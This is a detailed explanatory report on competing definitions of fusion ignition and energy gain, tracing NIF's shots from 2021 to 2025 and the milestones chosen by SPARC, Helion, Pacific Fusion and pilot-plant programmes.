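No instrument can directly measure these powers in a plasma a tenth of a millimetre across that burns for 89 trillionths of a second. Physicists have therefore used theory and simulation to derive tests based on quantities they can measure or infer. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues applied nine of these tests.

One criterion, by Lindl, multiplies the hot spot's pressure by its radius. Above a certain value of this product, alpha heating should double the temperature and raise the yield to about 30 times what compression alone would have produced. Another, by Omar Hurricane, chief scientist of Livermore's fusion programme, combines pressure, temperature and the duration of the burn. A third uses the number of neutrons and the share of them that lose energy by scattering on the way out, which indicates how dense the fuel is. Four more compare the temperature with the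 density multiplied by the radius, a measure of how well the fuel traps alpha particles and how long it holds together. An eighth requires the temperature rise to be still accelerating at the moment of greatest compression.

The remaining test, by Christopherson and colleagues, is the easiest to work through. It compares the energy of the alpha particles with the heat in the hot spot:

E_α ÷ 2E_HS > 1.4

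E_α is the total alpha energy and E_HS is the heat in the hot spot when the fusion rate peaks. The formula includes a 2 because only about half of the reactions have happened by that peak. The threshold of 1.4 comes from a large set of simulations and a simplified model of a hot spot burning into the shell around it.

Alpha particles carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so E_α was a fifth of 1.37 megajoules, or 274 kilojoules. The heat in a plasma is 1.5 times its pressure times its volume. The pressure was about 570 billion atmospheres and neutron images gave a volume of 640,000 cubic micrometres, so E_HS was about 55 kilojoules. Dividing 274 by twice 55 gives 2.5, well above 1.4.

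With the uncertainty of 6 kilojoules in the hot-spot energy, the result is still between 2.2 and 2.8. The test also assumes that all of the alpha energy stays in the burning fuel. If 93% stays, the figure Wurzel and Hsu use for NIF, the result is 2.3. The same calculation gives about 1.0 for the February shot and about 0.3 for the September 2013 shot.

Abu-Shawareb and colleagues calculated the likelihood that each shot had passed each test, given measurement errors. For the August shot, it was at least 99.6% for every test where they calculated it. But passing nine tests is weaker evidence than nine independent confirmations, because most of the tests rely on the same few measurements of temperature, pressure and size. The tests also differ in strictness. The February and March shots passed one of them with a likelihood of 100%, and Abu-Shawareb and colleagues acknowledge that some of the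 tests ignore cooling by expansion and so cannot distinguish ignition from a burning plasma. The better evidence for ignition is that the August shot passed the strict tests by a wide margin and every earlier shot failed them.

The paper's table of results also includes the 1997 definition, with the entry "No".

### Which definition should count

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory changed its description of the August 2021 shot over the following year. Its first announcement, carried by R&D World, placed researchers "at the threshold of fusion ignition". In early 2022, the laboratory still used the 1997 definition in its annual report. When the scientific papers came out in August 2022, its release, *Three papers highlight results of record 1.3 megajoule yield experiment*, placed researchers at the threshold of "fusion gain" and credited the shot with "scientific ignition". By then the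 physicists had finished their analysis and the laboratory had switched definitions, though the yield was unchanged.

Cartlidge (2022) reports in *National Ignition Facility's laser-fusion milestone ignites debate* that Hurricane, who wrote most of the paper, defended the physical definition as the one that really counts. He called breakeven "the next public relations event", but also said it was an important milestone that his team wanted to reach.

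Nothing changes in the plasma when target gain passes one. If a more efficient hohlraum had produced the same implosion from 1.3 megajoules of light, the target gain would have been above one with no difference in the fuel. The self-heating threshold, by contrast, marks a change in how the fuel behaves, and small improvements beyond it bring large increases in yield. It is also closer to what Lawson meant and to what the 1990 reviewers of the laser programme called ignition, so Livermore did not invent it to rescue a disappointing result. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues suggest that people had equated ignition with target gain for simplicity, because nobody had good methods for judging the power balance in an implosion until the 2010s.

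The argument for keeping the published threshold is that it makes the laboratory easier to hold accountable. The committee set it in 1997, before NIF existed, and Hurricane notes in his lecture slides that the Department of Energy adopted it. Calculating the target gain requires only two energies, both of which the laboratory measures fairly directly. The nine tests require models of the hot spot, and scientists in the programme, including Hurricane, developed several of the tests. An outsider can easily check the target gain, but has to trust specialists about the power balance in a hot spot. A laboratory that has missed its published goal also invites suspicion if it announces success by another definition, even a better one.

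Hurricane's definition is more informative for physicists, and there is strong evidence that the August shot met it. But the 1997 definition was the right one for judging whether NIF had achieved what its managers had promised, and the shot fell short of it by 28%. The paper's abstract gives the target gain as 0.72 and states that scientific breakeven "has not yet been achieved".

### Failure to repeat the record

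Hurricane and some of his colleagues wanted to reproduce the August result, but managers allowed only a few attempts, partly because few capsules remained from the same batch. Mark Herrmann, a senior Livermore manager, told Cartlidge there were three repeats, while Hurricane remembered four. The repeats, made over about three months, yielded from less than a fifth to about half of the August energy, so the best had a target gain of roughly 0.36.

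The leading explanation was defects in the capsules, which are made of industrial diamond. Tiny voids and pits in the shell grow during the implosion and push carbon into the hot spot, cooling it. The coating process that forms the shells gives varying results, and Hurricane compared it to baking bread.

He also pointed out that the repeats had met some formulations of the Lawson criterion, and said that the difference from August was "not as binary as people have been portraying". That is reasonable physics, since a small flaw in a capsule can have a large effect near the threshold, but it weakens the claim that ignition is a clear-cut event. The tests agreed about the August shot because it passed them all by a wide margin, but they gave different results for weaker shots, so whether a repeat had ignited depended on the test used.

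### The December 2022 shot

Livermore stopped trying to repeat the August shot and looked for a design that would tolerate imperfect capsules. A thicker shell keeps more of the damaging ripples away from the hot spot and holds the fuel together for longer, so that more of it burns. The new shell was about 10% thicker, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022). A heavier shell moves more slowly for the same push, so the engineers raised the laser energy by 8%, to 2.05 megajoules, after years of work on optics that could survive it.

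The team first tried this combination in September 2022. The implosion was not symmetrical enough, so for the next attempt the designers adjusted how energy passes from one set of beams to another where they cross. Annie Kritcher, the lead designer, compared the compression to squeezing a basketball to the size of a pea, with a drive that is uniform to about 1%.

The laser fired just after one in the morning on 5 December 2022. One measurement of the yield used pieces of very pure metal near the target, which neutrons made radioactive. Their radioactivity gives the number of neutrons, and each reaction produces one neutron. The yield of 3.15 megajoules corresponds to about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ reactions. Dividing the yield by the laser energy gives a target gain of 1.54, usually rounded to 1.5.

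The December 2022 result settled the dispute over the word "ignition", at least for NIF. Kritcher (2023) noted in a seminar talk, *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*, that the facility now met all definitions of ignition. The capsule had visible flaws, which encouraged the target makers because it suggested that the thicker design tolerated flaws better and that a better capsule would yield more energy.

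### The announcement

On 13 December, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, and other officials presented the result in Washington. The Department of Energy's *DOE National Laboratory Makes History by Achieving Fusion Ignition* (2022) defined the milestone as producing "more energy from fusion than the laser energy used to drive it", which means a target gain above one. The release used "ignition" and "scientific energy breakeven" interchangeably, in line with the 1997 definition, and gave both the laser energy, 2.05 megajoules, and the fusion yield, 3.15 megajoules.

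The press release did not mention the electricity used to power the laser. The line under its headline also left out the word "laser", saying that researchers had produced "More Energy from Fusion Than Was Used to Drive It". The release linked the result to clean power several times and quoted Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, as saying the advance "puts us on the precipice of a future no longer reliant on fossil fuels". Further down, it stated that many developments were still needed before laser fusion could power homes and businesses.

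The officials and scientists were more forthcoming when they spoke. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, told the press conference that the shot had taken "300 megajoules at the wall, two megajoules at the laser", as The Independent's *Nuclear fusion* (2022) reported. At a technical panel the same day, Herrmann raised the 300 megajoules in his opening remarks and explained that the laser's builders had sought to put as much energy as possible on the target, not efficiency, according to Rev's *Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Panel Discussion Transcript* (2022).

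Thomas (2022) found in *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* that all the speakers were also careful not to suggest that the route to practical energy was simple. In the article, Budil said that calculations showed a path to targets yielding hundreds of megajoules, but that "we're very distant from that right now". She thought a few decades of research on the underlying technologies could put scientists in a position to build a power plant, rather than the five or six decades people used to mention. Hruby (2022), head of the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons programme, put weapons research first in *NNSA Administrator Hruby's remarks at the NIF press conference* and described the result as "the first tentative steps" towards clean energy.

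### From target gain to the wall plug

Most of the electricity charges banks of capacitors, which discharge through flash lamps to energise the laser glass. Herrmann put this at about 300 megajoules, and Kritcher and Hurricane's slides give 300 to 400. The December shot yielded 3.15 megajoules, so its wall-plug gain was about 0.01 (0.0105 at the lower figure and 0.008 at the higher). This counts only the electricity used by the laser, not the rest of the building.

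The fusion energy and the laser energy together came to 5.2 megajoules. If NIF had been able to collect this as heat, a turbine with an efficiency of 40% would have turned it into 2.1 megajoules of electricity, less than 1% of what the laser had drawn.

The formula for engineering gain gives the target gain at which a plant using this laser would generate as much electricity as the laser consumes. The laser turned 300 megajoules of electricity into 2.05 megajoules of light, so its efficiency was 0.68%. Multiplying this by the turbine's 40% efficiency gives 0.00273. At engineering breakeven, Q + 1 must equal the reciprocal of this number, about 366, so the target gain Q would have to be about 365. If the laser draws 400 megajoules, the required gain rises to about 487.

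Nobody had proposed that NIF should break even on electricity, which would have required a gain of 365, or about 750 megajoules released in a single shot. Herrmann told Physics Today that NIF's target chamber could safely take 45 megajoules, and perhaps 100 after modest upgrades, so no change to the target could have made breakeven on electricity possible.

A power plant would use a more efficient laser than NIF's. At the 10% efficiency usually assumed, engineering breakeven requires a target gain of 24, and a practical plant needs about 100. The target gain achieved in December 2022 would have had to rise about 16-fold to reach engineering breakeven with such a laser, compared with about 240-fold with NIF's own. Targets would also have to be cheap, whereas NIF's capsules take months to prepare, and a plant would have to fire continually instead of about once a day.

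### The argument over "net energy gain"

Many reports described the December result as a net energy gain, or as more energy than it took to start the reaction. Critics objected that this left out the largest input. The Independent, citing the Washington Post, reported that the figures behind the declaration of success excluded the energy needed to produce the laser light. Even before the announcement, WRVO (2022), a public radio station, had published an NPR story in which Ryan McBride, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, called the result a big scientific step but warned that NIF was not producing power, because its lasers needed more than 300 megajoules of electricity.

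The word "net" is misleading because it suggests that all the energy used has been subtracted. The fusion energy exceeded the energy of the laser light by 1.1 megajoules, but it was about 297 megajoules less than the electricity used to power the laser.

NIF's defenders answer that the facility is for weapons research and was never a prototype power station. The December shot itself served that purpose, since scientists had placed materials near the target to expose them to the burst of neutrons. The budget also supports their account. Thomas reports that the weapons agency was spending about $580 million a year on inertial fusion, while the Energy Department had asked for only $3 million for inertial fusion as an energy source. Budil later told a meeting recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Fusion and Future Energy* that the work was for national security, that the system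 was "not very efficient", and that it was "not yet a power plant".

This is a fair answer to anyone who calls NIF a failure for using so much electricity, but it does not excuse the wording of the announcement. If the machine's efficiency is irrelevant because its purpose is weapons research, the result is also weak evidence about clean power, yet the Energy Department promoted it for both. One sentence in the release about the 300 megajoules would have prevented most of the confusion. Officials plainly were not trying to hide the figure, since they volunteered it aloud.

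The best defence of leaving out the electricity concerns the physics. Before 2021, it was uncertain whether any laser of this size could ignite a target. The weapons agency's own review concluded in 2015 that it was unclear whether NIF could do it. Budil recalled critics saying that the laser was too weak, that targets could never be precise enough and that the computer models were inadequate. The shot of December 2022 answered them, which no improvement in laser efficiency could have done. Wurzel and Hsu treat scientific gain as a measure of the remaining physics risk, and on that view the omission was justified.

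The December 2022 shot showed that a target can ignite and release more energy than the laser light that struck it, but not that it can reach a gain of 100. Reaching that gain also poses physics problems that better equipment alone would not solve. Michael Campbell, who led NIF's construction until 1999, told Cartlidge that gains of 50 to 100 would probably require abandoning the hohlraum and shining the lasers directly on the capsule, which is potentially more efficient but harder to do evenly. He did not expect commercial plants before the middle of the century.

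### Higher gains since 2022

Livermore repeated the December experiment on 30 July 2023 with a better capsule. The same 2.05 megajoules of light yielded 3.88 megajoules. A shot in February 2024 reached 5.2 megajoules, with a target gain of about 2.4.

The next improvement came from changing how tungsten was distributed in the diamond shell. Designers add tungsten to stop energetic X-rays from heating the fuel too early. It used to form a distinct buried layer, and simulations suggested that the layer's abrupt edges caused shell material to mix into the fuel. The target makers therefore made the concentration rise and fall gradually over 6 micrometres. In February 2025, a capsule of this kind yielded 5.0 megajoules, about 30% more than the July 2023 shot at the same laser energy.

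On 7 April 2025, the team tested the design again and got 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of light, a target gain of 4.13. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the improvement to a better-quality target and better delivery of the laser pulse. The yield rose 72% between two shots of the same design, which shows how sensitive it still is to small differences. S&TR reports that the best shots now burn nearly 12% of their fuel.

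| Shot | Laser energy | Fusion energy | Target gain | Wall-plug gain, at 300 to 400 MJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.92 MJ | 1.37 MJ | 0.72 | 0.003 to 0.005 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 MJ | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 | 0.008 to 0.011 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 MJ | 3.88 MJ | 1.9 | 0.010 to 0.013 |
| February 2024 | about 2.2 MJ | 5.2 MJ | 2.4 | 0.013 to 0.017 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 MJ | 5.0 MJ | 2.4 | 0.013 to 0.017 |
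| April 2025 | 2.08 MJ | 8.6 MJ | 4.13 | 0.022 to 0.029 |

Target gain and wall-plug gain rise in almost the same proportion, because the laser uses about as much electricity as before. Target gain has gone from below one to above four, while wall-plug gain has gone from less than 1% to less than 3%. With this laser, a wall-plug gain of one would require a target gain of about 145. For a plant with a 10% efficient laser, target gain now has to rise about sixfold to reach engineering breakeven, down from 16-fold, and about 24-fold to make the plant practical.

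By late May 2025, eight shots had exceeded a target gain of one. At least two more followed. One in June yielded 2.4 megajoules even though its hohlraum had windows to let X-rays out for an experiment. Another, on 1 October, yielded 3.6 megajoules and exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to the neutrons. Neither shot was meant to set a record. *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) still gives 8.6 megajoules as the highest yield, and Livermore had announced nothing higher by early December 2026.

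One reason is that debris has been damaging the laser's final optics, and funding delays held up the repairs. The facility's director, Brunton (2026), explains in *National Ignition Facility Update* that he temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules, less than it delivered in December 2022. He planned to refurbish the 32 worst-affected beamlines and return to 2.05 megajoules in the summer of 2026, then decide in the following financial year whether to return to 2.2.

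Livermore now generally uses "ignition" in the yield sense. At a meeting in June 2026, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Budil called the first shot to produce more fusion energy than laser energy "the fusion ignition event". S&TR keeps the phrase "scientific ignition" for August 2021. Evangelista defines ignition more loosely, as the point where a laser-driven capsule's energy output exceeds the energy input, but does not specify which input. If it is the energy the capsule absorbed, the August 2021 shot would qualify, since its output was nearly six times that amount.

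An upgrade due to begin operating in 2032, if it is funded, would add laser glass to empty slots in the amplifiers and raise the laser energy to 2.6 megajoules. Livermore expects yields above 30 megajoules, which would mean a target gain of about 12 and a wall-plug gain of up to 0.1 at present electricity use. Brunton's plans also include a successor to NIF in the 2040s with yields above 200 megajoules, still less than the electricity NIF's laser uses for one shot today.

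## The milestones private fusion companies choose: SPARC, Polaris and facility gain

Private fusion companies choose their own definitions of success, and three of them have set different milestones. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), in Massachusetts, is building a tokamak called SPARC to reach a Q above one. Helion, in Washington State, wants its prototype, Polaris, to turn some fusion energy into electricity, and avoids quoting Q. Pacific Fusion plans to release more fusion energy than its machine's capacitors store, and calls the ratio of fusion energy to stored energy "facility gain".

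None of the three companies had announced reaching its milestone by early December 2026. The milestones differ greatly in difficulty. Polaris could meet Helion's milestone even if it lost several megajoules of electricity in a pulse, while a facility gain of one is about 35 to 45 times NIF's best equivalent figure.

### SPARC and "net fusion energy"

SPARC is much smaller than ITER but has stronger magnets, with a field of up to 12.2 tesla. If the plasma's pressure rises in proportion to the magnetic pressure, doubling the field gives sixteen times the fusion power from the same volume, so a strong field can make up for a machine's small size.

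*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), an article on the company's blog, equates "net fusion energy" with a Q above one and names NIF as the only machine to have achieved it. This is scientific gain, so the comparison with NIF is fair. Scientific gain leaves out the electricity the machine draws, and SPARC will not generate electricity.

In design papers published in 2020, SPARC's physicists set a harder goal, a Q above 2. They predicted a Q of about 11, with 140 MW of fusion power, if the plasma holds its heat as well as the standard formula for tokamaks implies. They expected to reach 2 even if it holds heat 30% less well, a shortfall twice the formula's typical error. Phil Snyder, who leads plasma physics at CFS, told Shankland that because the machine is "designed to reach Q>10", a Q above one "is not an extremely difficult milestone".

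But a milestone with that much margin is less informative. Shankland writes that a Q above one will prove that the company has the core physics and engineering for ARC, the power plant it plans to build next. The plasma in a practical plant would mostly heat itself, however, and at a Q of one alpha particles supply only a sixth of the heating. SPARC will test such a plasma only if its Q rises well above one.

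The company's confidence rests largely on its magnets, which use high-temperature superconductors. Brandon Sorbom, its chief science officer, recalls that outside plasma physicists thought SPARC would pass a Q of one and doubted only that anyone could build the magnets. CFS tested a large prototype in 2021 and a second type, for pulsed operation, in 2024. It has since tested 13 of the production coils that surround the plasma, with nearly identical results. Operators could also pursue a Q above one in two ways, either by running the magnets at full field with the plasma in a less demanding state or by using a weaker field and a state that holds heat better at the plasma's edge.

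In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) aimed to run SPARC in 2025. In late August 2026 it still expected to start the machine "in coming months", first with a simple test plasma and then with progressively stronger pulses. Despite the delay, CFS raised $863 million in 2025 and another $1 billion in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

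Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) has also announced five peer-reviewed papers that it describes as "validating" the physics of ARC. Peer reviewers can find errors in predictions of ARC's plasma, but validating those predictions requires a machine that produces a similar plasma.

### How Helion recovers energy

Each pulse in Polaris starts when capacitors discharge through magnet coils at the two ends of the 19-metre machine. A ring of plasma forms at each end, held together by the magnetic field of its own current (a field-reversed configuration). The coils fire the rings at each other, and the rings merge in the middle, where stronger coils squeeze the plasma until it fuses. Fusion heats the plasma further, and the expanding plasma pushes back against the magnetic field. The changing field induces a current in the coils, which recharges the capacitors.

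Helion compares this to regenerative braking in an electric car. Singh points out in *Measuring electricity production from fusion* that most of the energy would return even if no fusion took place. Fusion therefore only has to make up the losses.

Kirtley (2025), the company's chief executive, uses this in *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* to argue that a plant can sell electricity with a Q below one. He uses Wurzel and Hsu's formula for engineering gain. If the capacitors release one unit of electricity and 0.9 units reach the plasma as heating, fusion at a Q of 0.5 adds 0.45 units, for a total of 1.35. If the coils recover 95% of that, 1.28 units come back. One unit recharges the capacitors for the next pulse, leaving 0.28 units.

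The arithmetic is right, but it depends heavily on the recovery and on the fuel.

| With 90% of the electricity reaching the plasma | Electricity recovered per unit, at Q = 0.5 | Q needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 95% recovery of all the energy | 1.28 | 0.17 |
| 60% recovery of all the energy | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 95% recovery, but with deuterium-tritium fuel | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The 60% in the second row comes from estimates based on 1960s machines. Helion considers these estimates out of date, as its conference abstract *Fundamental theory of the direct magnetic energy recovery* explains. In the third row, the coils cannot recover the neutrons' share of the fusion energy, because neutrons do not push on a magnetic field.

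Helion therefore plans to burn deuterium with helium-3, a light form of helium. That reaction releases its energy in charged particles, although side reactions between deuterium nuclei produce some neutrons. The fuel needs temperatures of 200 to 600 million degrees, according to Helion's *Frequently asked questions*. Helium-3 is very scarce on Earth, so the company would have to make its own from the deuterium side reactions.

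### From "net electricity" to "electricity from fusion"

In 2021 Helion announced that Polaris would demonstrate net electricity, possibly as early as 2024. It now describes the goal as "demonstrating electricity from fusion". *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports this as one of several changes the company made to its public goals in 2026, but Helion had already used the softer wording in slides it prepared for a local energy event in about 2023.

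To show electricity from fusion, Helion will measure the energy in the capacitors before and after a pulse. Singh gives the balance as

E_final = E_initial + E_fusion − E_loss

His team measures the losses by running the machine without fuel, and then with fuel but no fusion. Any energy recovered beyond what those runs predict must come from fusion. Suppose the capacitors release 50 megajoules and would recover 46 without fusion. If they recover 46.5, fusion has contributed half a megajoule of electricity and Polaris has met its goal, though the capacitors hold 3.5 megajoules less than before.

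For net electricity, the capacitors would at least have to hold more energy after a pulse than before it. Polaris can store more than 50 megajoules, and Singh puts the efficiency of the circuit above 90%. At 90%, a full discharge loses 5 megajoules, so fusion would have to return more than that to the capacitors. With deuterium and tritium, that would take over 25 megajoules of fusion energy, about three times NIF's record. Helium-3 would cut this to a little over 5 megajoules, but it is much harder to burn.

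Even with full capacitors, the machine might have used more electricity than it produced. A complete account would include the losses in charging the capacitors and the electricity used by vacuum pumps, cooling, controls and the equipment that separates tritium and helium-3 from the exhaust. It would also cover a long run of pulses, not just the best one.

Helion says it dropped "net" because the industry had never defined it well and the word "created more confusion than clarity". This explanation has some merit, since people have often used "net energy" for results that left out most of the input. But Helion could have solved the problem by stating which inputs it would count, and instead its new goal has no threshold for the input.

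Helion's better argument for ignoring Q is that customers buy electricity, and Q is a poorer measure of a machine that recovers most of its input energy than of one that uses that energy to make steam. Kirtley says the design deliberately trades physics risk for engineering difficulty, mainly in fast switches and power electronics. In October 2026 the company was in line for a federal award of up to $175 million to develop chips that handle its large electrical pulses more efficiently (Stiffler 2026, *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award*).

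The new goal is also hard to measure if the contribution from fusion is small. Singh describes the voltage measurements as more than 99% accurate. Stored energy depends on the square of the voltage, so a 1% error in voltage would be about a megajoule in a full bank. Some of that error should cancel, because the same instruments measure the voltage before and after the pulse. Helion may also look for the effect in only part of the bank, since its stated proof is that fusion returned energy to "a subsystem's capacitor bank".

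### What Polaris has shown so far

Helion's Polaris started operating at the end of 2024. In July 2025 a spokesperson told S&P Global (2025) that the company expected to demonstrate electricity generation that year. It did not, and in May 2026 Helion still listed the demonstration among its main remaining risks.

Polaris achieved fusion with tritium in January 2026, a first for a private company. Helion (2026) announced this in February, along with a plasma temperature of 150 million degrees, up from 100 million in the previous prototype, Trenta. That is about 13 keV, within the best range for deuterium and tritium but below the range for helium-3.

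The evidence for deuterium-tritium fusion is good. *How we conducted and measured D-T fusion* (Hua, 2026) describes several detectors that picked up different signs of it. Diamond detectors recorded neutrons at 14.1 MeV, the energy they get from deuterium-tritium reactions. Alpha particles left pits in a plastic-like film behind a filter, and copper foils became radioactive in a way that only such energetic neutrons could explain.

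How much fusion occurred is much less clear. The first pulse gave about ten times the neutron signal of a comparable deuterium pulse. Going by JET's conversion factor, an even mixture of deuterium and tritium should produce nearly 90 times as many neutrons as deuterium alone. The difference may be because the fuel contained little tritium, but Helion has not published the mixture, the total fusion energy, a Q or the change in the capacitors' energy. Hua writes that the company still has to increase fusion "by orders of magnitude".

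### Doubts about the physics

Two papers published in 2026 question whether Helion's approach can work. *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* calculates that a machine of this type, burning deuterium and helium-3 with a peak field below 25 tesla, would have to confine its plasma for more than 10 milliseconds. Helion lists a peak field of "15+" tesla for Polaris. Kirtley describes pulses of less than a millisecond, and the company's published requirement ranges from hundreds of microseconds to milliseconds.

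The same paper points out that most of the magnetic energy goes into the empty space around the plasma instead of heating the plasma. Kirtley maintains that nearly all the energy the field applies ends up in the plasma, because the plasma's pressure almost equals the pressure of the field outside it. But the energies can differ even when the pressures match, because the coils also have to fill the surrounding space with magnetic field.

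The coils lose a share of all the energy they handle, including energy that never reaches the plasma. If they handle 50 megajoules and lose 5%, fusion has to replace 2.5 megajoules. That requires a Q of about 0.05 if all 50 megajoules heat the plasma, but about 0.5 if only 5 megajoules do. The formula Kirtley uses covers the second case only with a much lower value for the share of electricity that reaches the plasma and a separate allowance for the energy recovered without reaching it.

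The other paper, led by the German plasma physicist Karl Lackner, is about the scaling argument that Kirtley (2023) published for the design. According to Neuhauser, Lackner found that the fuel's nuclei probably cannot stay much hotter than its electrons in a power plant, although Helion assumes they can. Electrons do not fuse, but hot ones radiate energy and take up part of the pressure the magnets can hold.

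Helion replies that each pulse will produce its fusion and return its energy before the temperatures even out. That could be true of a very short pulse, but a short pulse leaves less time for fusion. A pulse long enough to meet the first paper's requirement would make Lackner's objection harder to answer.

Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he says he is on the pessimistic side about every fusion company. *Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression* (2025) gives a more hopeful estimate, extrapolating from earlier experiments to a Q of about 2 for one plasma of this kind, which would be ample if the energy recovery worked as planned. It also states that Trenta's fusion performance was not yet good enough for a power source. Helion could settle much of this argument by publishing how long Polaris's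 plasmas hold their heat and how much fusion energy they release.

### The contract with Microsoft

Helion is already building its first power plant, Orion, in Malaga, Washington. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy the plant's electricity, and Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant* gives the amount as 50 MW. In July 2025, Helion (2025) said it was on track to provide energy to Microsoft "by 2028" under the agreement, with Constellation Energy marketing the power.

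Helion has since removed from its website a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. It now promises that the plant will "begin initial operations" that year, but does not define the phrase. The terms of the contract are not public, but Jackie Siebens, Helion's director of public affairs, told a conference in 2026 that they require Orion to "be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028". Neuhauser could not find out whether Orion would also have to supply electricity by then, and Microsoft declined to comment.

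Siebens also ruled out full power in 2028, and Neuhauser reports that it will not come before 2029 or 2030. This is close to the earlier plan, which World Nuclear News' *Helion begins work on fusion power plant* describes as coming online by 2028 and reaching 50 MW after a year of ramping up. The bigger change is that a plant could be connected and "operating" in 2028 without sending any fusion electricity to Microsoft.

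The Orion plant would also have to pulse ten times a second to supply 50 MW if each pulse yielded a surplus of 5 megajoules. Polaris has yet to show a surplus in any pulse.

### Pacific Fusion's facility gain

Pacific Fusion plans to discharge capacitors into a small metal cylinder of fuel. The current's magnetic field would crush the cylinder within about a tenth of a microsecond, much as in Sandia's MagLIF experiment. The company aims for a facility gain of one by 2030. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* reported in September 2026 that the company had recently broken ground on the machine in Albuquerque, New Mexico.

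Facility gain is fusion energy divided by the energy stored in the driver before the shot. It accounts for the energy lost between the capacitors and the target, which target gain leaves out. If a tenth of the stored energy reached the target, a facility gain of one would require a target gain of 10. Facility gain is slightly higher than wall-plug gain because it ignores the electricity lost in charging the capacitors and the electricity used by the rest of the building. If charging wasted 10%, a facility gain of one would be a wall-plug gain of 0.9.

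Pacific Fusion's choice of facility gain avoids the main complaint about NIF's 2022 announcement, which was that it left out the electricity used by the laser. The measure also favours the company's technology, since capacitors connected directly to a target can waste far less energy than a laser like NIF's. It is still the hardest of the three milestones to meet without building something close to a useful driver.

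The table compares the companies' measures for one unit of electricity. The figures for SPARC are based on typical efficiencies, and those for Pacific Fusion are based on a tenth of the stored energy reaching the target. Both sets of figures include a turbine with an assumed efficiency of 40%. The Helion column shows Kirtley's case for net electricity, not the goal for Polaris.

| | SPARC at Q = 1 | Helion at Q = 0.5 | Facility gain of one |
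|---|---|---|---|
| Energy delivered to the plasma or target | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fusion energy released | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Scientific gain (Q) | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Electricity recovered | 0.56 | 1.28 | 0.44 |

Helion's machine would have the lowest Q but would be the only one to produce surplus electricity, if its energy recovery worked as Kirtley hopes. Pacific Fusion's would have the highest Q but return the least electricity, because it loses most of its stored energy in each shot. It would need a facility gain of about 2.4 to generate as much electricity as it used. The usual rule of thumb for a practical plant amounts to a facility gain of about 10.

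The physics is also far from that point. No experiment driven by electric current has ignited its fuel, and Pacific Fusion is relying on a much larger current to achieve ignition.

### What outsiders have checked

No company has reached its milestone, so outsiders have had no final result to verify. They have been able to review SPARC's design and the calculations behind Pacific Fusion's design. Of the three companies, only Helion has a fusion result from the machine meant to reach its milestone.

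Helion's February announcement quotes three people who had seen results from Polaris. Ryan McBride, the Michigan nuclear engineer who had warned in 2022 that NIF was not producing power, said he had reviewed diagnostic data and seen evidence of tritium fusion and of temperatures above 13 keV. Jean Paul Allain, who heads the Energy Department's fusion science office, and Alan Hoffman, a longtime researcher of this type of plasma, also praised the results.

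McBride's statement meaningfully supports the claimed temperature and the presence of fusion, but it is not a published analysis that other physicists can check. None of the three vouched for any electricity from fusion. Helion publishes some results but keeps specific data private for commercial reasons. Livermore published the energies, uncertainties and methods behind its ignition claims, so critics could recalculate the gain. Checking a claim of net electricity from Polaris would require less physics. An independent engineer would need the voltage on the whole capacitor bank before and after each pulse, and a reading from the building's electricity meter.

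## Net electricity as the test: pilot plants and payment by milestone

Measuring electricity at a power plant's gate settles most arguments about gain, because the meter records all the electricity the plant buys and sells. Several public programmes now define success by this measurement and are planning pilot plants, small power stations meant to show that fusion can generate electricity and what a commercial plant would cost.

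No fusion machine has yet produced net electricity. In 2021 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, called for a plant that delivers at least 50 MW of net electricity at its peak, first for about three hours and later for about a year. Britain wants a plant that delivers more than 100 MW of net electricity by 2040. The US Department of Energy pays companies for steps towards a pilot plant, but none of the first five technical milestones it announced involved measuring a fusion plasma.

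### The 2021 definition of a pilot plant

The American definition, from the National Academies' *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021), requires a Q well above one and an electrical gain, Q_e, above one. Q_e is the electricity a plant generates divided by the electricity it needs to operate, averaged over time, so a Q_e of one is the same as an engineering gain of zero. The electricity needed includes that used by pumps and refrigerators, which Wurzel and Hsu's formula leaves out. Because Q_e is an average over time, it also counts the electricity a pulsed machine uses between pulses.

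The 50 MW minimum is based on cost as much as physics. The National Academies expected the first commercial plants to produce 100 to 500 MW, and a much smaller pilot would be little help in estimating their price. They also advised against a pilot as large as established power stations, about 400 MW and up, because it would cost too much.

| Phase | What the plant has to do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
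| 1a | Produce 100 to 500 MW of heat, with enough gain to make net electricity feasible later | At least 100 seconds |
| 1b | Generate at least 50 MW of electricity at its peak, with Q_e above one, and recover tritium from its blanket | About 3 hours |
| 2 | Keep generating until the internal parts need replacing | About a year at full power |
| 3 | Repeat this with several sets of parts | Several such periods |

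ITER could pass phase 1a if it reaches its goal of 500 MW of fusion power for at least 300 seconds at a Q of 10. It could not pass the later phases, because it has no turbine and will breed very little tritium.

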